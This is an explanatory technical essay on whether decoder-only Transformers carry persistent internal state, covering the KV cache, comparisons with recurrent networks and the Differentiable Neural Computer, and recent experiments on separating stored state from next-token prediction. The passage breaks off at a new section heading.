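# Do Transformers Have Persistent Internal State?

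## How a Transformer generates text, and three meanings of "state"

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by letting each element draw information from the others. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for translation, and most large language models now use a variant called the decoder-only Transformer. This variant works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes five hundred steps.

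The network's learned weights stay the same from one step to the next, so if a model seems to hold a plan, a guess or a running count while it writes, something else must carry that information. Researchers disagree about what carries it and whether to call it "state", partly because the word can mean the numbers inside one run of the network, the memory that later runs use, or the few concepts that shape an answer.

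### One step, from token to token

The sizes in this account are those of GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses this model as a reference for writing out the whole computation. GPT-2-small is tiny by current standards, but the order of operations has changed little.

Each token enters the network as a number, its index in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A learned table turns that number into a vector of 768 numbers, the token's embedding. The network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text (many newer models include position in the attention calculation instead). The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

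GPT-2-small has 12 layers. Each makes two additions to the residual stream, one from attention and one from a small feedforward network (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Writing LN for layer normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard scale, a layer turns $h$ into $h'$ like this:

$$\tilde h = h + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(h)), \qquad h' = \tilde h + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\tilde h))$$

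Because layers add to the stream, a result from layer 3 can still be there at layer 9 unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

Attention brings in information from other positions. At every position, each layer multiplies the normalised residual stream by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key describes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content on offer. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets the weight $a_{ij}$, and the output is a weighted average of values:

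$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{p \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_p/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Both sums stop at $i$ because a causal mask gives later positions a weight of zero. Each layer of GPT-2-small runs 12 of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with vectors of 64 numbers. It then joins their results, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

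The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to 768 and adds it to the stream. Attention is therefore the only operation through which one position can affect another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. So apart from the new token, everything that reaches the current step from earlier steps comes through keys and values.

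After the last layer, the network normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score $z_j$ for each vocabulary token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

Setting the temperature $\tau$ to 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and setting it close to 0 puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token. This calculation completes one forward pass, a run of the network from input token to next-token probabilities. The software then draws a token at random from the distribution. The draw happens outside the network, and the only information about its outcome that the network receives is the chosen token, which becomes input at the next step.

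### What a step leaves behind

Most of these numbers have no further use once the step is over. The residual stream at each layer, the MLP's 3,072 intermediate values, the attention weights, the query and all 50,257 scores can be discarded. *CryptoGen* (2026), a paper on generating text under encryption, states that the output at a given step depends on the new query and the stored keys and values, not on earlier queries.

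The model keeps each token's keys and values in the KV cache. For GPT-2-small, that is 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token. When a user submits a prompt, the model fills the cache for all of the prompt's tokens in one parallel pass, called prefill. It then decodes one token per step, and each step adds one more set of keys and values. The most recently sampled token has no entry in the cache until the next forward pass processes it.

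Keeping the cache reduces the computation needed to generate text without changing the result. Pakniyat proves from the causal mask that the result stays the same. Because no position can draw on later ones, adding a token to the end of a text leaves the vectors at all earlier positions unchanged, so the cached keys and values are the same as those a fresh run over the whole text would produce. Without the cache, the model would have to repeat that run for every new token, and the number of query–key comparisons in each layer of a run grows with the square of the text's length. With the cache, the model compares only the new token's query with the stored keys, so the work per step grows in proportion to the length.

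The cache can also carry much more information than the text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of systems in which models exchange internal vectors directly, puts the most that one sampled token can convey at about 15 to 17 bits, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The raw capacity of the vector that produced it exceeds 40,000 bits. Nobody supposes that a model uses every bit, but the gap explains why it matters whether later steps get only the chosen token or also some of the computation behind it.

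In the original form of attention, the size of the cache is easy to work out:

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{tokens} \times \text{width} \times \text{layers} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 is for keys and values, and the width is the length of the residual stream vector. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. At 2 bytes per number, its keys and values for 4,096 tokens take up about 2.1 GB, or roughly half a megabyte per token. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) measured 2.18 GB for that model at that length in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*.

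Current models use smaller key-value formats. In Llama-3-70B, groups of eight query heads share one set of keys and values, which cuts the cache to an eighth of what the original design would need. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that this model still needs 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a single text of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed vector from which attention recovers the keys and values. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), that takes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, compared with 65,536 uncompressed. For its successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a cache about 2% the size of a common shared-head design's at a context of a million tokens. Sharing keys and values and compressing them both reduce the memory each token takes, but the cache still grows with every token.

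### The recurrent standard

Before Transformers, the usual network for language was the recurrent neural network, and people who doubt that a Transformer has state usually have this older design in mind. A recurrent model carries a stored state forward and rewrites it at each step. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give the rule in its general form:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

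The new state $s_t$ depends on the previous state $s_{t-1}$ and the current input $x_t$, and training determines the function $f$. Suppose the inputs report people entering and leaving a room. A recurrent model could keep only the number of people in the room, changing it from 3 to 4 when somebody enters, without recording who came or when. A Transformer reading the same reports keeps keys and values for every arrival and departure, and has to use attention to compute the total from them when a question requires it.

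The size of the store differs too. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026), which adds a recurrent state to a pretrained model, notes that such a state takes the same space however many interactions came before it. An observation no longer in the text can still influence later predictions through the state, but the model must select what to keep as the information arrives. Mozer and colleagues write that recurrent networks filter their input into a narrow summary, while Transformers keep the whole history and select from it later, as needed.

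It would be convenient if the formula alone separated the two designs, but it doesn't. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, write ordinary decoding as

$$(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the KV cache and $o_t$ is the final residual stream vector of the current step. Oren and colleagues arrive at much the same place by treating a Transformer as a recurrent network whose state is a matrix that gains a row with each token. Pakniyat calls the cache an exact internal state, because the cache and the incoming token together fix both the next cache and the next set of scores.

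A standard Transformer is distinguished by its $f$, which appends the new keys and values to the cache and leaves every earlier entry unchanged. The cache therefore grows at every step, while the output of attention stays the same length. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) blurs this difference a little by describing the cache as a compression of the history into a fixed-length representation for the current query, which fits the output of attention better. The disagreement is over whether an append-only record, which the model could rebuild from the text, plays the same role as $s$ in a recurrent model.

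Some current models contain both kinds of store. *Minima-KV* (2026) describes Qwen3.6-27B, in which only 16 of 64 layers keep a growing cache. The other 48 each keep a fixed-size recurrent state. "Standard Transformer" here means a model in which every layer uses attention over the full cache.

### Three meanings of "state"

People use "state" to mean several things, so it helps to give each a separate name. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" can illustrate all of them. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The correct continuation is "8", and getting there takes two steps: identifying the web-spinner as a spider, then retrieving a spider's leg count. The sizes given here assume a model with the dimensions of the 2.1 GB example and one token per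 word, which makes 11 tokens.

**Activation state** is the set of internal vectors that the network computes at one position during one forward pass. At the word "is", the residual stream starts as little more than the embedding of "is". Each of the 32 layers updates it, and after the last layer its value favours "8" as the next token. Including the starting value, that makes 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, plus the queries, keys, values and MLP activations. The software discards nearly all of this once it has sampled "8".

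**Computational state** is everything from earlier steps that the next step's computation depends on. In a standard Transformer, that is the KV cache or, equivalently, the text from which the model could recompute it. After the prompt, the cache holds keys and values for 11 tokens, about 5.8 MB. The next forward pass takes "8" as input, computes its query, key and value in each layer, and compares the query with the keys of all 12 tokens, including its own. The keys and values at "is" were part of the activation state while the network was computing them, and they are part of the computational state from then on.

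**Workspace state** is the small set of concepts that, at a given position, is available for report and for many later computations. Here that set includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Anthropic researchers found it in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a technique that lists the words an internal vector disposes the model to produce, now or later. When they swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every position and left the rest unchanged, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". This is good evidence that the model used the concept to reach its answer. However, different computations shared the concept within a single forward pass, and the experiment does not show that "spider" lasts into the step after "8". At that step, the model might retrieve the concept through keys and values from earlier positions, or it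 might derive it again from the words about webs.

These are working definitions, and the literature does not follow them. Liu uses "hidden state" for the output of a Transformer layer, which is activation state. *CSR* (2026), a paper on fast inference for robots, uses "computational states" for what a model caches and reuses. The Anthropic paper describes a model introspecting on its "current state", meaning something close to the workspace. Pakniyat uses "state" for the vectors passing through the layers, the string of tokens and the KV cache, though the mathematics makes clear which is meant each time. Less formal discussions don't make the meaning clear. The claim that "a Transformer has no state between tokens", for example, is true of nearly all the activation state and false of the computational state. Only experiments that span several steps can determine whether it is true of the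 workspace state.

### Layers, tokens, turns and sessions

"Persistent" is also ambiguous, because information can last over very different spans. The shortest span is across layers within a single step, as when the residual stream carries "spider" from the middle of the network to the layers that produce "8" in a fraction of a second. Mozer and colleagues rightly distinguish depth from the order of the tokens, because information that survives from layer 10 to layer 20 has persisted through only part of one computation. That alone gives no reason to expect it to be present at the next token.

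The KV cache and the text are what persist from one token to the next. Most of the dispute about internal state concerns this multi-token span, which also includes calls to outside tools. According to Pakniyat, generation stops when the model emits a tool call and resumes after the tool's result is added to the context as more tokens.

A conversation turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. Between turns the model may not be running, and the service that runs it determines what is kept. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning a developer's program sends the full conversation again with each request. Anthropic also offers a trial feature that keeps the conversation on its own servers, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

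A model doesn't always have to recompute everything when the same text is sent again. OpenAI saves keys and values after a request and reuses them when a later request begins with the same text, which is called prompt caching. On its recent models, a saved entry stays eligible for reuse for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the developer pays more to write it. The opening text has to match in full, and the request must reach a machine that holds a copy. Otherwise, the model processes the text again, which takes longer and costs the user more. Keys and values can therefore persist between turns, but the conversation can continue without them.

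The longest span is between sessions, where a session is a whole conversation. A new session starts with the same weights and a new text. Prompt caching can also work across sessions, for instance when thousands of conversations open with the same instructions from a developer, but then it preserves only the model's processing of those instructions. Anything particular to an earlier conversation can affect a new one only if software outside the network stores it and puts it into the new prompt. A chatbot can greet a returning user by name this way, even though the network itself carried nothing over.

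In the strong sense, a model has state only if it has a persistent variable, a stored quantity that keeps its identity across steps, affects later behaviour and changes according to an update rule. The variable must also have its own forgetting policy, a rule for when its contents decay, when new information overwrites them and when the model deletes them.

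## Whether a cache that can be recomputed from the text counts as state

The case against calling the KV cache state begins with a fact that nobody disputes. Software can delete the cache halfway through a reply, run the text through the model again and carry on as before. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. The model's weights do not change while it writes.
2. Given the weights, the tokens determine every key and value in the cache.
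3. If the software deletes the cache and recomputes it from the text, the model's predictions stay the same, apart from rounding.
4. Therefore only the text persists from one step to the next, and the cache merely saves time.

On Hacker News, a user called xg15 argued that any reasoning that spans many tokens has to go through the text. In xg15's example, a model writes, as part of its reasoning, that the second choice looks best. The next step receives exactly the same input as it would if a user had typed those words into the prompt. Another user, miven, replied that the keys and values persist too, and that each new set builds on the ones before it, but agreed that the model would run without the cache. By the end, the two seemed to agree about how the network works and to differ mainly over what to call it.

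The premise about the weights is true but gives the argument little support. The cache is separate from the weights, as *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) points out, so it can change while they stay fixed. The argument depends on the premise that the cache can be recomputed from the text.

### Deleting the cache and rebuilding it

In March 2026, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, put recomputation to a direct test. They start from the way layer $\ell$ produces the key and value at position $p$:

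$$K_p^{(\ell)} = R_p\,\bar h_p^{(\ell)}\,W_K^{(\ell)}, \qquad V_p^{(\ell)} = \bar h_p^{(\ell)}\,W_V^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the normalised residual stream vector entering the layer, the two $W$ matrices are learned weights, and $R_p$ is a rotation that encodes the position. Anyone with the residual stream vector and the position can therefore compute the key and the value, so storing them adds no information.

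Researchers tested whether the cache could be recomputed in six small models, from SmolLM2-135M to Gemma 3-4B. They recorded the keys, values and residual stream vectors during a forward pass, then computed the keys and values again from the vectors. In every layer with full attention, the recomputed keys and values matched the originals exactly. They then asked each model to explain why the sky is blue, once with the cache and once rerunning the whole text at every step. All 30 tokens matched in all six models, though the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. Five of the models also gave the same answers with and without the cache to 500 multiple-choice questions from the HellaSwag benchmark.

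Another of their experiments used two prompts, one asking for the capital of Australia and the other asking which language people speak in France. They replaced the second prompt's residual stream with the first's at a single layer. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities it gave for the Australian prompt. This result follows from the architecture, because once the first prompt's vectors are in place, the remaining layers complete the first prompt's forward pass. The experiment is still a useful check that the code keeps no information anywhere else.

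Qasim and colleagues also propose storing residual stream vectors in place of keys and values. They calculate that for Gemma 3-4B this would take 5 KB per token instead of 136 KB. But computing a layer's keys and values requires the vector from that layer, and this model has 34 layers, so storing all the vectors would take 170 KB, more than the cache itself. One vector is enough only if the model runs the layers again to get the others. Since a vector from the very bottom of the network holds little more than the identity of the token, most of the saving comes from repeating the model's computation.

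The scheme also failed on the 29 layers of Gemma that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. HellaSwag accuracy fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the same as random guessing. According to the researchers, the stored keys in those layers encode a position within the window, so keys recomputed from the position in the text came out wrong. This looks like a fault in the scheme rather than evidence that the cache can't be recomputed, since Gemma produced the same 30 tokens when the researchers reran the whole text.

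None of this rules out persistence, and Qasim and colleagues do not claim that it does. They call the residual stream the state that carries the information. A step that reads stored residual stream vectors depends on earlier steps just as much as one that reads keys and values. Concluding that only the text persists requires the further premise that the tokens also determine those vectors.

In exact arithmetic, cached and uncached generation give the same results. On real hardware, rounding can cause visible differences, because the two methods add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding after each addition can make the totals differ. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared the two methods in LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. With 16-bit numbers, all 31,500 pairs of runs diverged at some point, but with 32-bit numbers, no token changed in tests on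 600 examples per model.

Some of the 16-bit differences are too large for rounding alone to plausibly explain. In Mistral, for instance, the internal vectors of the two runs were almost unrelated after the first layer of an early step (a cosine similarity of 0.015), which suggests that the runs were already processing different tokens. The paper's controlled comparison is more believable, and there the 16-bit format changed the chosen token about 1% of the time. Rounding errors can make a rebuilt cache differ slightly from the one the software deleted. But these errors carry no information about the conversation and nearly vanish at higher precision, so they give no serious reason to reject the argument.

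### The comparison with a Differentiable Neural Computer

One can also argue that a Transformer lacks state by comparing it with a machine designed to have memory, such as the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), which Graves, Wayne and colleagues described in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016). The DNC joins a neural network, called the controller, to a memory matrix that the controller learns to read from and write to.

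The controller is typically a recurrent network, so it has its own hidden state. To write, the DNC selects a location in the matrix, erases some or all of its contents and adds new content. It can find a location by comparing a key with the contents. It also keeps temporal links, which record the order in which it wrote to the locations, so it can move from one item to the next whatever they contain. DeepMind (2016), which developed the DNC, also lists a usage record that shows how the machine has allocated its memory.

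Tang and Xie (2026), in *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers*, simplify this design until it resembles an attention layer. They replace the recurrent controller with a feedforward one, which turns each input into a key and a value and keeps nothing afterwards. They remove erasing and overwriting, so each token adds a row to the memory and existing rows never change. They also remove the temporal links and addressing by location, so the machine can look things up only by content.

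In the example of people entering and leaving a room, a DNC could keep the count in one location, erasing the 3 and writing a 4 when somebody enters. A Transformer can only put the new count in a new cache entry, and whatever represented the 3 stays where it was.

Tang and Xie's proof does not establish the exact correspondence they claim. It scores the current key against the stored values, whereas attention scores the current query against the stored keys and uses the values only for the output. Adding a query and a store of keys would fix the proof without changing the point about write-once memory. The word "stateless" is more misleading, because it applies only to the controller. The stripped-down machine still has a memory that lasts from step to step, and Tang and Xie write that the machine depends on earlier inputs only through this memory. Calling the whole machine stateless therefore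 assumes that external memory is not state.

### Recurrent networks are recomputable too

The trouble with the recomputation argument is that it would also rule out the standard example of state. The inputs to a recurrent network determine its hidden state just as completely as the text determines a cache. Take a network whose state is a single number, starting at 0 and following the rule

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

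Inputs of 4, 2 and 6 produce these states:

$$h_1 = 0.5 \times 0 + 4 = 4, \qquad h_2 = 0.5 \times 4 + 2 = 4, \qquad h_3 = 0.5 \times 4 + 6 = 8$$

If the recurrent network's state of 8 is deleted, feeding in 4, 2 and 6 again restores it. The weight of 0.5 never changed, the inputs determined every value, and recomputing the state doesn't change what happens next. Every premise of the argument therefore holds for recurrent networks, so if it showed that the cache isn't state, it would show that a recurrent network's state isn't either. The Hacker News example has the same problem, because a recurrent language model ends up in the same state whether it generated the words itself or a user typed them.

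One could consistently say that neither kind of network has state, but that would be an unusual use of the word. A bank can recompute an account's balance from the list of transactions, but the account still has a balance.

Whether earlier inputs are kept depends on the software around a network, not on whether the network is a Transformer or recurrent. A sceptic could point out that this software commonly keeps a Transformer's text, while a recurrent network can discard its inputs. But a service could also log every input to a recurrent network, and a Transformer can continue writing from its cache after the software has deleted the text. A cached model computes the next step from stored keys and values rather than the earlier words, and researchers can change its output by altering those keys and values while leaving the text alone. Oren and colleagues say their description of the Transformer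 as a recurrent network also applies without a cache, since each step still depends on the earlier keys and values even if the model has to recompute them.

Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, makes recomputability look even less useful as a test. In standard attention, the weight on an earlier position depends on the exponential of $q \cdot k$. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) replaces this exponential with the product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function that transforms each vector separately. The model can then add up the contributions of earlier tokens as they arrive:

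$$s_i = s_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\,v_i^\top, \qquad z_i = z_{i-1} + \phi(k_i), \qquad o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top s_i}{\phi(q_i)^\top z_i}$$

Software can run this model in two ways. It can store every key and value and sum over them at each step, like a Transformer with a cache, or it can keep only the running totals $s$ and $z$, like a recurrent network. The outputs are mathematically the same. If keys and values have 64 numbers each and $\phi$ preserves that length, the totals take up 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 numbers per head however long the text is. The stored keys and values exceed that size at the 33rd token. It would be odd to say that the model gains a state when the software switches methods. (A standard Transformer cannot make the same switch, because no finite $\phi$ reproduces the exponential exactly.)

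The toy network does differ from a cache in that its inputs cannot be recovered from its state. The inputs 4, 2, 6 end at 8, but so do 0, 4, 6 and 8, 0, 6. A cache would hold separate entries for 4, 2 and 6, and a later step could still look up which came first. Larger recurrent states can distinguish many more histories, but any state of fixed size can distinguish only a limited number. A single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, while GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion texts of three tokens.

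### An exact state, but hardly a summary

In systems theory, the state of a system is whatever is enough, together with the next input, to determine the next state and the output. Nothing else about the past then matters. In October 2026, Pakniyat proved that the cache meets this definition. Writing $X_n$ for the cache after $n$ tokens, $w$ for the next token and $z$ for the scores that the model computes from them:

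$$X_{n+1} = F(X_n, w), \qquad z = G(X_n, w)$$

The proof uses the causal mask, which keeps earlier tokens' vectors unchanged when a new token is added. The network can therefore compute the new token's vectors using only that token and the cached keys and values. $F$ appends the new keys and values to the cache, and $G$ turns the new token's final-layer vector into scores.

Pakniyat says the result is bit-for-bit identical to rerunning the full text. This holds mathematically but not in every 16-bit implementation. The proposition also assumes that the text still fits in the context window. If software drops the oldest tokens but keeps the later cache entries, those entries may still contain information from the dropped tokens, which a fresh run over the shortened text would not reproduce.

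So the cache is a state in a precise and standard sense, even though the software can recompute it. But this definition is loose enough that the text meets it too. Appending $w$ to the text gives the next text, and running the network over it gives the scores. Pakniyat uses the text as the state when modelling generation as a whole. The proposition therefore cannot show that the cache, rather than the text, is the state.

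Pakniyat also makes a stronger claim, that the cache is a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient if it keeps everything in the data that bears on a given question, here what comes next. It is minimal if it also merges all histories whose differences don't affect the answer. In the toy network, the number 8 is minimal for predicting later values of $h$. The sequences 4, 2, 6 and 0, 4, 6 both produce this state and have the same future. The list of inputs is sufficient but not minimal, because it keeps those two sequences apart.

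The proof does not address minimality. The claim would be false if it were about storage, because GPT-2-small's cache takes about 295,000 bits per token at 16 bits per number, while the token's index fits in 16 bits.

The formal definition concerns which histories the statistic merges by giving them the same value. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the final position. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The researchers give weights for which it is not zero, which rules out the first case, and show that training by gradient descent does not move a model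 into the exceptional set. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

They also recovered exact texts from the internal vectors at every position. Their algorithm tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one produces the observed vector, then repeats this at each later position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem in GPT-2 and attributes the difficulty to the computation, since each set of vectors has only one correct text.

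The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so it must have exceptions at finite precision. GPT-2-small's final vector has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. That is too few bits to distinguish all possible texts of 787 tokens, and the model accepts up to 1,024. This limit does not apply to the cache, which grows with every token.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from internal vectors to predicted probabilities. If it holds, no two texts lead to exactly the same prediction, so there are no equivalent histories to merge. The cache would then be minimal, but so would the text and any other record that distinguishes between all texts, so this minimality gives no reason to call the cache a summary.

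In practice, how much of the cache a model can lose without much harm matters more. Oren and colleagues capped the cache's size and, once it was full, dropped the token with the lowest attention score at each step. On a test set of books, models with an eighth of the full cache came within 0.4 points of the full model's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The models needed half the cache to answer questions about research papers. Qasim and colleagues tested the same method and four others on two small models. Even with three-quarters of the entries kept, the output matched the full model's on only 6% to 28% of tokens. This measure counts exact matches, though, and a model can choose different words without writing a worse answer. Together, the two papers suggest that much of the cache affects the precise wording and less of it affects the quality.

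Oomerjee and colleagues also reject the view that the cache is a single compressed summary. They point out that the final cache contains every earlier cache, so it could reproduce the model's predictions at all previous steps as well as the next one. A summary made only to predict the future would not need to do that. They also claim that training maximises the information the cache keeps about the input, but their theorem shows only that good prediction requires a certain minimum. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* calls the cache a sufficient statistic without calling it minimal, which is about as much as the proofs support.

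### Appending without revising

A cache grows with the text, while a recurrent state stays the same size, so the two differ even if recomputability does not distinguish them. In an example from *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the cache exceeds 300 GiB at a million tokens.

The model never revises a cache entry after computing it. In the text "The meeting is on Tuesday. Correction: it is on Thursday," the model computes the keys and values at "Tuesday" before it reaches the correction. Entries at "Thursday" and later positions can take the correction into account because attention at those positions can read everything that came before. As miven noted, new tokens can therefore update the "state" while the old cache stays the same. But the entry for "Tuesday" remains available, and every later step that needs the day has to give the correction more weight.

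In the toy recurrent network, each new input halves the influence of everything before it, so ten steps later the 8 contributes less than 0.01 to the state. Because the update rule has already reduced the influence of old inputs, whatever reads the state does not have to choose between old and new ones. Mozer and colleagues argue that arbitrary state dynamics require recurrence of this general form, partly because a network of fixed depth can carry out only a limited number of successive updates. Some experimental models, including the one Oomerjee and colleagues built, rewrite their caches, but a standard Transformer has no operation for doing so.

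An append-only record can still represent a changing quantity, as a list of transactions represents a bank balance. Finding the balance requires adding up the transactions, unless an earlier entry gives a running total. A Transformer could likewise compute the current value from the whole record each time it needs it, or store a partial result in the cache for later steps to use.

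## What earlier activations leave for later steps

A partial result in the cache helps only the later steps that can read it. The architecture determines which layers can read it, and several recent experiments test how much models use what they store.

### Up through the layers, then across

Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream vector that enters it, so layer 10's keys and values at a given position contain results from layers 1 to 9 at that position. Layer 10 can read them at every later position, where the rest of layer 10 and all higher layers can use the result. Information can therefore move up through the layers at one position or across to a later position at the same layer, but never down to a lower layer.

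Information can alternate between these moves. If it has to rise $n$ layers and cross $m$ positions, the number of possible routes is

$$\binom{m+n}{n} = \frac{(m+n)!}{m!\,n!}$$

For one layer and two positions, there are three routes: cross both positions and then rise, rise and then cross both, or cross one, rise, and cross the other. For ten layers and ten positions, there are 184,756. People who argue online that language models can read their own earlier computations sometimes cite this count. The count is correct and shows that the routes exist, but it doesn't show how much information travels along them. Whether values can pass on nearly everything in the residual stream also depends on the model. GPT-2-small has enough capacity, with 768 value numbers per layer for a stream 768 wide. Llama-3-70B has 1,024 for a stream 8,192 wide, so the values at any one layer can preserve at most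 an eighth of the stream's dimensions.

Activations never pass from a higher layer to a lower one, so the layer where a result first appears determines which layers can use it at later steps. Suppose that in a 32-layer model, layer 16 produces "spider" at the word "is". That result can enter the keys and values of layers 17 to 32, but the bottom 16 layers cannot read it at the next step. A result that first appears in layer 32 enters no keys or values, so it affects the scores for the next token and is then discarded.

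The only way for such a result to reach the bottom of the network is through a written token, whose embedding enters at layer 1. A token can convey at most about 17 bits, as Liu calculated, but all 32 layers can then work on them. A model that writes "the animal is a spider" can use its full depth for the next stage of the reasoning. If it leaves the word unwritten, only the top half of the network can build on the stored result. (The same restriction is what makes prefill parallel. If the top layer at one position fed the bottom layer at the next, the model would have to finish each token before starting another.)

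### Predicting the next token and storing for later ones

Training gives a model a reason to put useful things in the cache. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, show this by splitting the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big]$$

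Here $\ell_i$ is the error in predicting the token after position $i$, $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at that position, and $T$ is the length of the text. Both terms act on the same vectors. The first improves the prediction at position $i$, and the second improves the keys and values at that position for later predictions.

Later steps can use earlier activations even if the model computed none of them purely for later use. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) separates two possibilities. Under "pre-caching", a model computes features that don't help with the next token but will help later. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that are best for the next token are also the ones that later positions need. The researchers used myopic training, which leaves out the part of the gradient that carries later positions' losses back to earlier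 positions. They found much less pre-caching in GPT-2 than in a model trained on an artificial task designed to require it. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

Later evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps to predict upcoming tokens from a single residual stream vector in Gemma 2. Pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features that served the next token directly. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But a linear map can only pick up information that already points towards a particular future token, so it would miss a stored fact that later layers have to combine with something else. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's processing of the prompt reveals about its later output. This fell to about a fifth of its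 starting value by ten tokens ahead.

If the two jobs compete for room in one vector, giving each its own vector should produce a better model. In July 2026, Monea and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra position after every token. The ordinary position reads the token and supplies keys and values that the model keeps. The extra position predicts the next token, and the model discards that position's keys and values after a window of 64 tokens. The researchers trained models of 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web text.

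They also trained two controls with the same extra positions. One kept the keys and values from both positions permanently. The other kept only those from the extra position, so a single vector again had to make the prediction and serve later steps. For the largest models, the results were as follows (the loss is the average prediction error in nats, and lower is better):

| Design | Validation loss | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
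|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 2.458 | 63.2% |
| Extra positions, everything kept | 2.411 | 64.3% |
| Extra positions, both jobs in one vector | 2.410 | 64.8% |
| Extra positions, jobs separated | 2.390 | 66.3% |

Separation helped at every size, but Monea and colleagues overstate its contribution by calling it the key component. The control that did both jobs in one vector achieved about 70% of the improvement in validation loss, presumably from the extra computation alone. Separation mattered more on four other collections of text, where the control achieved only 37% of the improvement.

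In another test, they hid all but the most recent 64 lasting keys and values in trained models. The loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the separated models as in the control that did both jobs in one vector. The separated models had evidently come to rely more than the control on information stored long before.

*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further, with a model in which the computation that predicts the next token reads the cache but writes no keys or values to it. With one billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, this model reached a loss of 2.867, compared with 2.896 for a standard one. Training took 1.57 times as long, but switching to the new design 42.5% of the way through reduced that to 1.33 times and kept 94% of the improvement in loss.

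The advantage shrinks when the standard model gets the same resources. At equal training time, the fully separated model was ahead by only 0.005 nats, and at an equal number of arithmetic operations it was behind by 0.006. The models that switched partway stayed ahead on both measures. Separation therefore looks like a modest gain in efficiency. It matters more for the question of state, because it shows that a language model can work well when the vectors it keeps for later steps are separate from the ones it uses to make predictions. In a standard Transformer the same vectors do both, so it is hard to tell whether a given feature is there for the current prediction or for later steps.

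### Putting a concept into the cache

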